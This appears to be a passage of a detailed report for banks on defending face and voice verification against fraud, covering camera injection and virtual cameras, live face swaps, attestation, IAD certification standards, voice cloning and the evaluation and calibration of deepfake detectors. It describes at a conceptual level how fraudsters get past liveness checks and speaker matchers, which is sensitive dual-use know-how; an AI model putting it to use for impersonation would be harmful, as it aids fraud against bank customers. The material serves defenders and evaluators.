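| Route | A false camera that the app takes for a real one; replacement of a real camera's images on their way to the matcher | Protection against tampering with the camera or app, analysis of data about the session |
| Content | Genuine recordings; altered material such as face swaps and morphs; wholly synthetic faces | Detection of replays and of traces left by editing, unpredictable requests, human operators |

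A bank needs to check both the content of a video and the route it took from the camera. Suppose a fraudster buys a genuine video of Ana and injects it. A deepfake classifier has no manipulation to detect, but a check on the route may detect the false camera. If the fraudster instead shows a face swap on an excellent screen in front of the real camera, the route check finds nothing wrong, and only the content can reveal the attack.

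If a route check misses 10% of attacks and a content check misses 20%, the two together miss 2%, provided their errors are independent. They may not be, because a fraudster skilled enough to hide the route probably has a better deepfake too. Using both checks also adds up their false rejections of honest customers, as with the matcher and the morph detector at a border gate.

### How a live face swap works

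Face-swap software finds the fraudster's face in each video frame. A neural network converts a photograph of the victim into a list of numbers representing identity, much as a matcher does. A generator then draws a face with the victim's identity and the fraudster's pose and expression. The software pastes this face into the frame, blends the edges and adjusts the colour. At 30 frames per second, the software has about 33 milliseconds to process each frame.

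The victim's face turns whenever the fraudster's does, so a prompt that defeats a recording does much less against a live swap.

Pasting a face into a video can leave traces. The pasted face may be sharper or smoother than the neck, its outline may flicker, and a hand passing in front of it may cause errors. Extreme side views are also difficult to generate, partly because training photographs contain fewer of them. But a dim, compressed phone video hides many of these traces.

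### Checking the phone and the app

*Attestation* gives the bank's server evidence about the phone and app sending the video. The server sends the phone a fresh random number. Secure hardware in the phone signs this number together with facts about the device, such as whether it started with an unaltered operating system and which app made the request. The server checks the signature with a key it trusts. An emulated phone should be unable to produce a valid signature, and the fresh number prevents anyone from reusing an old signature.

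Attestation checks the phone's software but not what the camera is pointed at, so an unaltered phone filming a tablet screen passes. It can also miss an attacker who takes control of the operating system after the phone has started. Some honest customers have old or modified phones that fail the check. If the bank sends them to a web page instead, fraudsters can use that page too, and a web page on a laptop usually can't provide equally strong evidence.

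Many apps also look for signs of tampering while they run, and their developers scramble the code to make it harder to study. These measures slow an attacker down, but the app still runs on a device that the attacker owns, so the server should require more proof than a message from the app that its checks succeeded.

Phones protect their own unlocking better than they protect a selfie taken in a bank's app. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Measure biometric unlock security*, a phone's biometric system counts as secure only if an attacker who controls the operating system still can't insert synthetic data. The bank selfie normally goes through the ordinary camera software, which doesn't have to meet that standard.

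For Ana's later logins, the bank can therefore store a secret key in her phone, to be released when she unlocks the phone. This does not help with a new applicant, because the phone can confirm that its usual owner is present but not that the owner is the person on the identity card.

### Signing pictures at the camera

*Signed capture* protects the picture itself. The camera, or a secure chip connected to it, signs each image before any app can change it. If someone alters even one pixel afterwards, the signature no longer matches.

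Ordinary processing, such as cropping or compressing a selfie, also breaks the signature, so the app has to send the signed original with the processed image or have trusted software sign the result again. Manufacturers need a way to cancel stolen keys, because a thief with a camera's key could sign any picture. Signed capture does not replace presentation attack detection (PAD), because a camera that photographs a screen still produces a valid signature.

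The larger obstacle is that few cameras offer attestation, and many webcams and built-in cameras have no such protection. Biometric Update reports that experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider attestation in a camera's built-in software technically possible but don't expect it to become mandatory soon.

### Detecting virtual cameras

A bank can also test whether the camera behaves like a physical one. In *Virtual camera detection* (2025), Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues at Verigram, a company in Kazakhstan, tried this with logins through a web browser.

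Their web page asked the camera for a series of frame heights and frame rates, some standard and some odd. It recorded each request, the setting the browser reported, the setting that took effect and how long the change took. A physical camera often needs a moment to adjust its hardware, while a virtual camera changes only software. In one pair of example sessions, four of the physical camera's six changes took about 92 to 210 units of time, presumably milliseconds, while none of the virtual camera's changes took more than 1.6.

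No single sign works for all phones, browsers and cameras, so the researchers trained models based on decision trees to combine several signs. Their data included 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, which used still images, synthetic videos or live face swaps. They trained the models on 60% of the data, tuned them on 20% and tested them on the remaining 20%.

| Attacks accepted (APCER) | Genuine users rejected (BPCER) |
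|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

The paper describes the rate of false alarms as low, but its results contradict that. Even at the loosest of these settings, a bank with 10,000 genuine logins a day would reject 1,460 of them and still accept one attack in ten. The bottom row is barely meaningful because the test data contained only about 560 attacks, and 0.1% of 560 is roughly half an attack.

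Attacks were also unevenly spread across operating systems, making up 225 of the 234 sessions on Linux computers but only about 4% of those on Android. A model could gain accuracy just by detecting camera responses typical of Linux, without learning much about virtual cameras. Anyone buying such a detector should ask for separate error rates for each operating system.

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues report noticeably better results with a larger dataset. They suggest running the detector at a loose setting and leaving the remaining attacks to other checks. Given these error rates, it would be better still if an alarm led to further checks instead of a refusal.

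The method covers only virtual cameras, so it can miss an attacker who replaces the images from a real one. An attacker could also falsify the camera's answers. The researchers thought this would probably take more effort than it was worth. That may be true for a single fraudster, but it is less convincing if a programmer can do the work once and sell the result to many others.

### Asking for something unpredictable

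The coloured flashes described in the previous section also help against injected recordings. If each attempt has a 1 in 4,096 chance of success, an attacker who makes 90 independent attempts has about a 2% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bank's server should choose the colours, accept each sequence only once and look for the reflections itself. If the phone app does this instead, an attacker may be able to change the sequence or the verdict.

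A face that correctly reflects the coloured flashes is strong evidence against an old recording but weaker evidence against a live face swap, because the flashes light the fraudster's real face and the software may carry that light over to the victim's. The swapped reflections may be too faint or arrive late, but bright rooms also make reflections faint and slow connections delay them, so a strict limit would reject honest customers.

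### Classifiers that look for face swaps

A deepfake classifier is a neural network trained on many genuine and manipulated faces. It may learn artefacts specific to the generators in its training data instead of something common to all face swaps. When a new generator blends edges differently, the artefacts the classifier relied on can be missing.

The single-image morph detectors in NIST's tests had the same weakness and missed most morphs made with unfamiliar software, though their error rates don't apply to face swaps.

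Deepfake detectors can also fail on unfamiliar footage. A detector trained on sharp studio videos may mistake the effect of a cheap phone's smoothing filter for manipulation, or miss a face swap because compression has removed the fine detail. An attacker can also add an adversarial change to the video to fool the detector.

Researchers at Penn State studied commercial liveness services in 2022 and found that those with deepfake checks detected far fewer deepfakes than their providers claimed. Generators and detectors have both changed since then, so the result may not hold for today's products, but it is a reason to be sceptical of advertised figures.

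A single accuracy figure is little help in judging a deepfake detector. Liang (2026) reports in *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox* that Ping An achieved more than 96% accuracy in a trial scheme run by Hong Kong's banking regulator. A program that calls every video genuine is 99% accurate if only 1 in 100 test videos is fake. Even if half are fake, a detector with 96% accuracy could be missing 8% of them. A bank needs to know the share of deepfakes missed and the share of genuine users rejected, measured at the same threshold.

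To find out how well a classifier detects new attacks, a tester should use videos from generators that were left out of the training data. If the developer trained on generators A to D, the test should use generator E, with videos from phones that were also absent from training. Splitting one large collection of videos at random makes the test much easier, because every generator then appears in both the training and test sets.

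### Eight financial apps and five software kits

Most banks buy their face checks from a vendor as a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code for other companies' apps. In 2026 Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo presented tests of such kits on Android phones.

Strike's *DEFCON 34* is the researchers' own account of their talk at the DEF CON hacker conference in August. They had permission to attack seven targets among banking and other financial apps. They got past all eight of the liveness frameworks their work covered, which came from four SDK families. One deepfake video scored 0.94 for face match and 0.96 for liveness.

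The figures had changed by November. *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it* (Laskov, 2026) describes a newly released presentation of the research that covers eight apps and five SDKs, all vulnerable to at least one of the attacks. The August account mentions more than six months of work and the November one eight months, so the new figures probably reflect further testing or a different way of counting.

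The result does not show that every attack worked on every app, or that every success was an injection. The researchers also used prints and masks, which they say succeed because vendors loosen their thresholds to avoid rejecting genuine users in bad light. A success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. The sample was also small, and nothing suggests that it was random.

The evidence is still strong because the targets were financial apps, not research models. According to Strike, the SDKs made their security decisions on a phone that the attacker controlled, and their checks could not inspect the whole phone. Some SDKs offered optional deepfake detection, but it was switched off in the apps the researchers tested. A bank should therefore test the app its customers receive, not only the SDK it bought.

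By contrast, Citadelo's *Innovatrics black box biometric security assessment* says that the security company spent 16 days testing one identity verification product, including with injection attacks, and did not get past it. Borgogno and Bernardo spent six months on eight frameworks, or about three weeks on each, so Citadelo's effort was not obviously smaller, though they could reuse what they learnt from one product on the next. Citadelo sells such assessments, and its report covers only one product. Together, the two tests suggest that products differ, and that a failed attack is reassuring only to the extent that the attackers were skilled and had enough time.

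### How an IAD evaluation runs

CEN/TS 18099, published in November 2024, specifies how laboratories should test injection attack detection (IAD). The method comes from computer security, where testers try to break a product and then judge how hard it was.

The laboratory pairs routes with kinds of content and tries to get each pair past the product. If one succeeds, the laboratory has *identified* a weakness. It then tries to repeat the attack, and if that works too, it has *exploited* the weakness. Testers also check that the product still accepts genuine users. Carta describes three levels (basic, substantial and high), which differ in the number of attacks, days of testing and other requirements.

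The testers rate the difficulty of each attack on seven factors, according to the contents list reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, equipment, access to the product, access to the victim's biometric data, and scrutiny. A harder attack has a higher total. In Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article, David Yambay of the test laboratory iBeta says he believes the substantial level covers attacks rated up to 39 and the high level covers those rated up to 49.

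Attack ratings can fall over time. Suppose an attack scores 45 because it needs an expert and several weeks of work. A year later someone sells a program that automates most of that work, and the score drops to 35. The attack now belongs to the substantial level, but products that had already passed at that level did not have to withstand it.

iBeta gives a product credit for stopping an attack whichever part of the system stops it. That makes sense, because a bank cares about the outcome. But the result then belongs to the complete system that the laboratory tested. A bank that uses the same SDK with a different server or with an option switched off may not get the same protection.

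The specification leaves out several things:

- Presentation attacks, which other standards cover. A product can pass an IAD test and still accept a mask.
- Attacks at other points in the system, such as changing the matcher's score or replacing a stored template.
- The quality of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips.
- Fakes that the system rejects because of poor image quality, presumably so that a blurred deepfake doesn't count as a success for the detector.

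Attestation and signed capture depend on cryptographic keys, but the specification excludes cryptography. The laboratory can see whether an injection succeeds, but the specification does not require it to examine how well the developers protected the keys. A bank that depends on those keys needs a separate security evaluation of that protection.

### What the rules require

The specification is provisional and initially valid for only three years. After two years, the national standards bodies comment on whether to turn it into a full European standard. An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is in preparation. Its first draft, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), builds on the European text and also excludes cryptography. The ISO/IEC project page lists it as a working draft whose comment period has closed.

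The iBeta article gives 2027 as the planned publication date for the ISO standard. Allgrove estimated in early 2026 that the standard would need almost two more years to mature, which would mean late 2027 or early 2028. Experts are still discussing a minimum list of routes that every laboratory would have to test. No vendor can yet hold a certificate for the finished standard, even if it advertises one.

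European rules on identity checks already refer to CEN/TS 18099. According to Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes*, ETSI 119 461 requires high-level IAD certification and an equivalent PAD assessment for its "Extended" level of identity proofing. Companies need that level to issue credentials for the EU's digital identity wallets or for qualified electronic signatures, which have the same legal force as handwritten ones. Other app operators may not have to meet this level, but they can ask their suppliers to.

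Biometric Update's *Unissey levels-up biometric injection attack detection certification* reports that the French company Unissey earned a certificate for injection attack detection at the substantial level and aimed for the high level in 2026. The substantial certificate would give a bank evidence of basic resistance, but would not satisfy the ETSI rule.

In the United States, the latest version of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* also contains IAD requirements. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against the guidelines, has added criteria for these requirements, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

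It is less clear whether the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login and identity products, tests for injection attacks. The January 2025 version of its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) defines IAD but lists only matching and PAD as in scope. The requirements have covered deepfake videos since 2023, but as presentation attacks, with the fake shown to the camera. The alliance's *Face Verification* page, by contrast, lists injection attacks among the threats that its certification tests. Allgrove also says that FIDO has added IAD requirements to a separate programme for biometric components. A FIDO logo alone doesn't show whether anyone tried an injection attack on the product, so a buyer should ask which programme and which version of the requirements applied.

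### Reading a certificate

The FIDO Alliance (2024) issued a certificate to iProov, a British company that sells face checks, for its Dynamic Liveness product. Ingenium, an accredited laboratory, evaluated the product in June 2024 under version 4.0 of the requirements. It falsely accepted 0.021% of impostors, or about 1 in 4,800, falsely rejected 0.14% of genuine users and accepted 0.00% of presentation attacks by impostors. These are good results, but the certificate gives no figure for injection attacks.

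iProov later took a separate IAD test at Ingenium, according to Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test*. A bank that relied on the 2024 certificate for protection against injection would have relied on a test of something else, even though the product may have resisted injection well.

That certificate remains valid until January 2028, about three and a half years after the evaluation. Face-swap generators and injection tools will have changed many times by then. Allgrove argues that an IAD test provides less assurance over time and that laboratories need to repeat it regularly. His laboratory earns money from repeat tests, but the argument holds because attackers can move on from the methods of 2024.

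An IAD certificate shows that particular testers, with limited time, could not bypass one version of a product using attacks up to a stated difficulty. It does not measure how likely the next attack is to fail. Carta, who edited the specification, warns that no system is free of vulnerabilities.

Before accepting a certificate, a bank should check that it covers the version, operating system and settings its customers will use, since a test of an Android app is not evidence about a web page. The bank should also ask how many genuine users the product rejected at the same settings, and require a new test after any major change to the app or when a new kind of injection tool appears.

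## Protecting speaker verification from cloned voices

A bank can use its own app to collect evidence about a customer's phone and camera, but an ordinary telephone call provides only sound, with no such evidence about the microphone. The caller may have fed a generated voice straight into the line. A bank that recognises customers by voice therefore depends heavily on the recording and needs a synthetic speech detector as well as a voice matcher.

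### How a matcher represents a voice

A speaker matcher compares embeddings as a face matcher does, but computes them from sound. When Ana enrols, the bank records her speaking a few sentences. Software cuts the recording into overlapping slices, typically about 25 milliseconds long, and measures the energy at different frequencies in each slice. A neural network detects patterns in these measurements and pools them over the whole recording, so that long and short sentences produce embeddings of the same length.

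As with faces, developers train the network to tell people apart despite changes such as different words, a cold or a worse phone. The training recordings normally come from real people, so the network isn't trained to detect artificial voices. A faint metallic tone in synthetic speech may resemble the effect of a bad line, which the network has learnt to ignore.

A good clone of Ana's voice has the pitch, resonance and accent that distinguish her from other people, so its embedding is close to hers. Many cloning systems take a speaker embedding of the victim as an input, so they are built to reproduce the same kind of measurement the matcher uses.

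### Two ways to copy a voice

A *text-to-speech* system converts typed text into a sequence of speech sounds, predicts how the target voice would pronounce them, and generates a waveform. To clone a voice, the operator either trains the system further on recordings of the victim or gives a ready-made system a short sample to imitate. Researchers call the second method *zero-shot* cloning.

*Voice conversion* starts with the fraudster's speech. Software separates the words and intonation from the sound of the voice, substitutes the victim's voice and rebuilds the waveform. According to *Expose Your Disguise* (2026), live systems now do this with a delay of under 100 milliseconds. Because conversion keeps the fraudster's rhythm and emphasis, it suits a live conversation better than speech generated from typed text. It also leaves traces of the fraudster's voice, which might one day help investigators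 identify the fraudster.

Asking the caller to repeat a random phrase stops an attacker who has only an old recording of Ana, but both kinds of cloning system can produce the phrase in her voice.

A fraudster may not need a recording of the victim's voice. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes an attack called Foice, which generates a voice from a photograph of the victim's face, using the link between face shape and voice. The survey reports high success rates against commercial speaker verification, with WeChat among the targets. On the evidence scale used earlier, this moves voice cloning from a digital laboratory result to a test on a commercial product.

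### Clones against a strict threshold

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, measured how often cloned voices pass a matcher. They trained three free cloning systems on 20 minutes of genuine speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers, half of them women. They set the matcher's threshold for a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, so that about one ordinary impostor in 10,000 would pass.

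| Cloning system | Method | Clones accepted | Average similarity to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVC | Voice conversion | 43.1% | 0.558 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Text-to-speech | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| Bert-VITS2 | Text-to-speech | 82.7% | 0.679 |

Two genuine recordings of one person typically scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the average Bert-VITS2 clone scored well inside that range. The matcher accepted clones from even the least successful system about 4,300 times as often as it would accept an ordinary impostor.

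The paper's abstract makes the attack sound easier than it was in the experiment. It refers to commercial speaker verification systems and to cloning models trained on "very small samples". The matcher was a research model, ECAPA-TDNN, which Hong and colleagues trained themselves on a public speech dataset. The 20 minutes of clean speech used for cloning would be hard to find for most bank customers, though not for a politician or podcaster. The paper lists GPT-SoVITS as needing only 30 seconds to two minutes of speech, but does not measure how often clones made from so little would pass.

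The paper also doesn't report what share of genuine speakers the matcher rejected at the chosen threshold, and the clones went to the matcher as files, without passing through a telephone line or a detector. The acceptance rates are therefore good evidence of how an unprotected matcher performs, but at best a rough guide to how a working bank's system would perform. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in their first report on the ASVspoof 5 contest, where they ran a matcher of the same design on English speech. Its equal error rate (EER) was about 5% for ordinary impostors and much higher for synthetic ones.

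### Detectors built on pretrained speech models

A speech-deepfake detector classifies speech as generated or genuine, whoever the speaker seems to be. Older detectors measured hand-picked features, such as the distribution of energy across frequencies. Most of the best detectors now build on a large network pretrained on unlabelled speech.

Developers pretrain such a network by hiding parts of a recording and training it to predict what belongs in the gaps. This needs no labels, so the training data can be very large. XLS-R, the network that Hong and colleagues used, learnt from 436,000 hours of speech in many languages. Developers then add a small classifier and train the combination on labelled examples of genuine and synthetic speech. Because the network has already learnt how natural speech usually continues, it is a good starting point for finding where a recording departs from natural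 speech.

Hong and colleagues trained several detectors on voice clones they had made. A traditional detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 12.43%. AASIST, a modern classifier, had an EER of 1.37% on its own and 0.83% when XLS-R supplied its input. The tests used speakers who were absent from the training data, but the clones came from the same three systems.

### What ASVspoof 5 tested

ASVspoof 5 is the largest public test of such detectors. Wang and colleagues report results from 53 teams. Earlier contests in the series took their genuine speech from about 100 people in a studio, whereas this one used audiobook readings that almost 2,000 volunteers recorded in their own rooms with their own microphones. The final evaluation for the detection task contained 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes from 16 attacks, none of which appeared in the training data.

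The seven adversarial attacks among them applied a specially designed filter to synthetic speech. A filter strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, somewhat as a room or a cheap loudspeaker does. The attacker tunes it against a model, much as one would tune a change to an image. One filter, Malafide, targets the detector, and another, Malacopula, targets the speaker matcher. (Sounds that carry hidden commands to a voice assistant are also adversarial, but they involve nobody's identity.)

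Teams could enter under *closed* rules, which allowed only the contest's own training data for detectors, or *open* rules, which also allowed outside data and pretrained networks. Team T45 entered under both.

| | Closed training | Open training |
|---|---|---|
| Best EER of any team | 8.61% | 2.59% |
| EER of team T45 | 14.33% | 2.59% |

Pretrained networks probably account for much of T45's improvement, since almost all the leading open entries relied on them. But T45's open entry also combined six models instead of four and used more varied training data, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of pretraining alone.

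Under the closed rules, Malafide made one text-to-speech attack much harder to detect. Malacopula had less effect on the detection task, which involved no matcher, but it noticeably raised the typical penalty for errors when teams had to submit a combined matcher and detector. Under the open rules, adversarial attacks were still harder than ordinary ones, but by a much smaller margin.

The hardest attack to detect under the closed rules was the oldest kind in the contest, a system that joins together short pieces of recorded speech. Its output contains real speech rather than speech generated by a neural network, which may be why detectors trained on neural fakes missed it. Under the open rules, it was among the easiest to detect. Tests should therefore include old cloning methods as well as new ones, because fraudsters may use either.

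*Neural codecs* made detection harder in both conditions. A codec compresses sound for storage or transmission. A neural codec uses one network to turn speech into a short code and another to rebuild the sound. Many cloning systems generate speech with similar networks, so genuine speech that has passed through a neural codec can carry the same traces as a fake. Wang and colleagues found that one neural codec, Encodec, gave the detectors more difficulty than telephone compression or MP3, though open training again reduced the errors considerably.

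*What Counts as Real?* (2026) found that detectors can also confuse harmless processing other than compression with forgery. It tested them on speech that software had restored or given a different voice quality. If phones and meeting software start routinely rebuilding speech with neural networks, a detector that treats traces of such a network as proof of fraud will reject honest callers.

### Putting a price on errors

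In place of the EER, ASVspoof 5 used a *detection cost*, which weights the two kinds of error:

cost = *β* × (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

*β* = (cost of one rejection / cost of one accepted fake) × (1 − *π*) / *π*

Here *π* is the expected share of fakes among all recordings. The organisers assumed that 5% were fake and that accepting a fake was ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine recording, so *β* is 1/10 × 0.95/0.05, or 1.9.

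A detector that rejects 3% of genuine callers and accepts 4% of fakes has a cost of 1.9 × 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.097. In 1,000 calls, of which 950 are genuine and 50 fake, it rejects 28.5 genuine calls on average, at a cost of 1 each, and accepts two fakes, at a cost of 10 each, for a total of 48.5. With no detector, the bank would accept all 50 fakes, at a cost of 500. Dividing 48.5 by 500 gives 0.097 again, so a detector with a cost of 1 does no better than accepting everybody.

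The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only one call in 1,000 is fake and the other assumptions stay the same, *β* rises to 99.9 and the same detector's cost rises to about 3.04, three times the cost of using no detector. If, at that same rate of fakes, accepting a fake costs 1,000 times as much as rejecting a genuine call, *β* falls to about 1 and the detector's cost to 0.07. A bank should put its own fraud rate and losses into the formula before comparing products, since a ranking based on the contest's values may not suit it.

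### The best detector that accepted everything

Each detection cost also depends on a threshold. ASVspoof 5 ranked teams by their lowest possible detection cost, using thresholds chosen with the correct answers known. A bank has to set its threshold without those answers, so the organisers also calculated the cost at a preset threshold.

| Entry, open training | Cost at the ideal threshold | Cost at the preset threshold |
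|---|---|---|
| T45, ranked first | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| T27, ranked third | 0.094 | 0.138 |

The preset threshold assumes that each score is a *log-likelihood ratio*, the logarithm of the ratio of the recording's probability if it is genuine to its probability if it is fake. With *β* = 1.9, expected loss is lowest when the detector accepts every recording that scores above −log 1.9, or about −0.64. T45's scores ran from 0 to 1, all above this threshold, so the detector would have accepted every fake.

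T45's detector was good at ranking recordings from suspicious to genuine, but its scores were on the wrong scale. Adjusting scores so that a preset threshold works is called *calibration*. T45's scores can be calibrated by replacing each score *y* with log(*y* / (1 − *y*)). A score of 0.2 becomes log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, and the system now rejects the recording. Wang and colleagues found that this change alone brought T45 close to the best calibration possible. The rules had encouraged log-likelihood ratios but not required them.

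This correction doesn't change how the recordings rank by score, so it can't change the EER or the detection cost at the ideal threshold. A buyer who sees only those two figures can't tell a calibrated detector from one that would accept every clone once deployed.

### Why good detectors fail on unfamiliar speech

Like face-swap classifiers, speech detectors make many more errors on material that differs from their training data. When Hong and colleagues tested their best detector on clips from eight text-to-speech systems it had not been trained on, its EER rose from 0.83% to 24.84%. The test used only 157 genuine and 169 synthetic clips, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 32%, but even the lower figure would be far too high for a bank. Most of the synthetic clips came from closed or demonstration systems, whose developers may have published only their best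 clips.

If the matcher and the detector made errors independently, about a fifth of clones as good as Bert-VITS2's would pass both when they came from an unfamiliar system (0.827 × 0.248 ≈ 0.21). The detector would also reject about a quarter of genuine callers.

The same detector had EERs of only 3.48% and 4.59% on two English datasets from the 2021 ASVspoof contest, although its classifier was trained on Mandarin. In this case, an unfamiliar language apparently raised the error rate less than an unfamiliar way of making fakes.

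After the ASVspoof 5 contest, four of the five leading teams in the open condition ran their detectors on 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings from each of several other collections.

| EER on | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 15.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 25.6% |
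| ASVspoof 2021, compressed | 11.6% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| Celebrities and politicians, from the web | 14.7% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% |

Only one of the 20 results on other collections is below 10%. Most of these collections contain older and cruder fakes than ASVspoof 5, so better cloning can't fully explain these results. The detectors had also learnt features of one collection, such as its rooms, microphones and processing, that weren't useful on the others.

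Detectors can do much worse if they aren't updated. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight published detectors, without retraining them, on English and Spanish fakes from ten recent synthesis systems. The best had an equal error rate (EER) of 28.98%, and five were close to guessing or worse. None had an EER below 41% on fakes from the voice converter Seed-VC.

Sharma and Wang also compressed the fakes or added noise to them. MP3 compression raised the best detector's EER from 26.7% to 48.4%, while white noise lowered it to about 17%. The improvement is probably misleading because the dataset includes processed versions of the fakes but not of the genuine recordings, so noise itself could have served as a sign of forgery. It would be a less reliable sign on a real telephone line, where genuine callers' speech is noisy too.

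A detector can also perform much worse in service than its EER suggests. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) took a detector with an EER of 0.21% on its home dataset, fixed the threshold there and tested it on the web recordings of celebrities and politicians. With an EER of 11.2% on these recordings, the detector seemed weaker but still usable. At the fixed threshold, however, it accepted only 0.3% of the fakes but rejected 78.7% of the genuine recordings, too many for a bank to keep using it.

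### Training and calibration that helped

Of the improvements with a clear result, training with noise takes the least effort. When Hong and colleagues added noise at one tenth of the speech's power, their detector's EER rose from 0.83% to 16.24%. They then retrained it on recordings that a program called RawBoost had distorted in various ways, and the EER fell to 2.55% on noisy speech and 0.53% on clean speech. The paper does not show that this retraining also helps with unfamiliar cloning systems.

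Mixing datasets gives a smaller and less predictable benefit. Wang and colleagues trained one detector on different combinations of the 2015, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 training data, then tested it on 14 datasets. With all the test recordings pooled, the EER was 15.20% after training on ASVspoof 5 alone and 12.65% after adding the 2015 data. Adding the 2019 data as well raised it to 14.09%. On a collection of fakes made with neural codecs, no training combination got the EER below 21%.

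A detector's training data needs as much variety in genuine speech as in fakes. *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2026) compared a detector trained on fakes from many generators with one trained on genuine speech from many sources. On web recordings, the first tended to mistake genuine speech for fake, and the second tended to miss fakes. A bank that regularly adds new cloned voices to its detector's training data, but no recordings of new customers, may therefore see more false alarms.

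Recalibrating scores can correct a threshold that no longer fits. Zhou and Wang tried this without knowing which of the new recordings were fake. One method treated the quarter of recordings with the highest scores as genuine and the quarter with the lowest as fake, then recalibrated the scores to separate the two groups. On the web recordings, this cut the share of genuine speech rejected from 78.7% to 47.3% but raised the share of fakes accepted from 0.3% to 1.5%.

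On another dataset, where 96% of the recordings were fake, the same method made the detector accept everything, because even the quarter it treated as genuine was mostly fake. At a bank, by contrast, nearly all callers are honest, so the lowest-scoring quarter would be mostly customers with bad lines. It would be safer to recalibrate with calls that staff have confirmed as genuine and with clones that the bank has made and played through its own telephone system.

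The bank also has to recalibrate its detector for new kinds of attack. In *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026), a study of how detectors treat men's and women's voices, thresholds calibrated for one kind of attack produced false alarm rates above 70% when the attack changed.

### How commercial detectors compare

Most banks will buy a detector, and vendors' own figures are little help in choosing one. According to the *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* from Podonos, a company that evaluates speech technology, the vendors all advertise around 99% accuracy, each on its own test set and at its own threshold. Podonos therefore tests every detector on the same 4,524 English clips and keeps the answers secret. Half the clips are fakes, which come from about 25 cloning systems. Each detector has to use its normal threshold, so poor calibration lowers its score.

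The company in first place, Neural Defend, has published the full results from October 2026 (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026, *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*). They cover 28 systems, including these five:

| Detector | Genuine speech flagged as fake | Fakes missed | Clips declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% | 0% |
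| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% | 0% |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% | 17.2% |
| NII AntiDeepfake, free to download | 0.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

Thirteen of the 28 systems were at least 95% accurate, up from two in May, but most of the free ones did little better than guessing. The leading commercial detectors have now overtaken the academic models that Sharma and Wang tested, at least on clean recordings. Products also differ widely in how often they flag genuine callers. With 10,000 genuine calls a day, Neural Defend's rate would mean about ten false alarms and Pindrop's about 620.

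The test is easier than detecting cloned voices in a call centre. People read aloud in good conditions, and the genuine clips come from three well-known public collections that many developers use for training. A detector might do well partly by recognising the sound of those collections. Podonos has released versions of the clips with telephone compression but has not yet released results for them.

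The results also warrant some caution because most companies run their own detectors and submit the answers, and each can decide whether to publish its result after seeing it. Podonos ran Hive's and Reality Defender's systems itself, but it no longer offers that service, so those results may be for older versions.

Detectors do worse on fakes collected from real use. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test on freshly generated deepfakes in which even the best commercial detector had an EER of 13.5%. Calls through meeting software are another problem, because the platforms alter the sound in undisclosed ways. *RTCFake* (2026) contains 600 hours of speech sent through such platforms, which a buyer could use to test a product on such calls.

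### Asking the caller to whisper

A bank can also ask the caller to perform a task that a voice converter handles badly. In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) asked 100 people to perform 20 such tasks while reading sentences aloud, then converted the recordings into other participants' voices to produce 1.6 million fakes. A program scored each recording on whether the speaker had performed the task, how many words were lost and how natural the speech sounded.

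The table gives the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine recording. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Genuine speakers who complied | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | Not applicable | 56% |
| Playing instrumental music in the background | 96% | 98% |
| Cupping a hand over the mouth | 87% | 97% |
| Saying foreign words | 99% | 97% |
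| Whispering | 95% | 92% |
| Holding the nose | 43% | 63% |
| Clapping | 85% | 51% |

The ten best tasks had an average AUROC of 88.7%. Converters learn mostly from ordinary speech, which would explain why they handle whispering and muffled speech poorly. Clapping failed as a task because the converter turned each clap into a burst of noise that the program accepted as a clap.

The tasks become less effective as converters improve. Mittal and colleagues report that a newer converter had made six of nine tasks from an earlier study ineffective, and the main converter they used is now several years old. A bank would have to test its tasks against current converters and replace those that no longer work.

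An informed attacker could also adapt, for instance by converting the voice first and adding the music afterwards. The bank can choose tasks at random, but noise suppression in an honest customer's phone may also remove the music. A whisper carries little of the normal voice, so the bank would still need a sentence spoken normally for the matcher.

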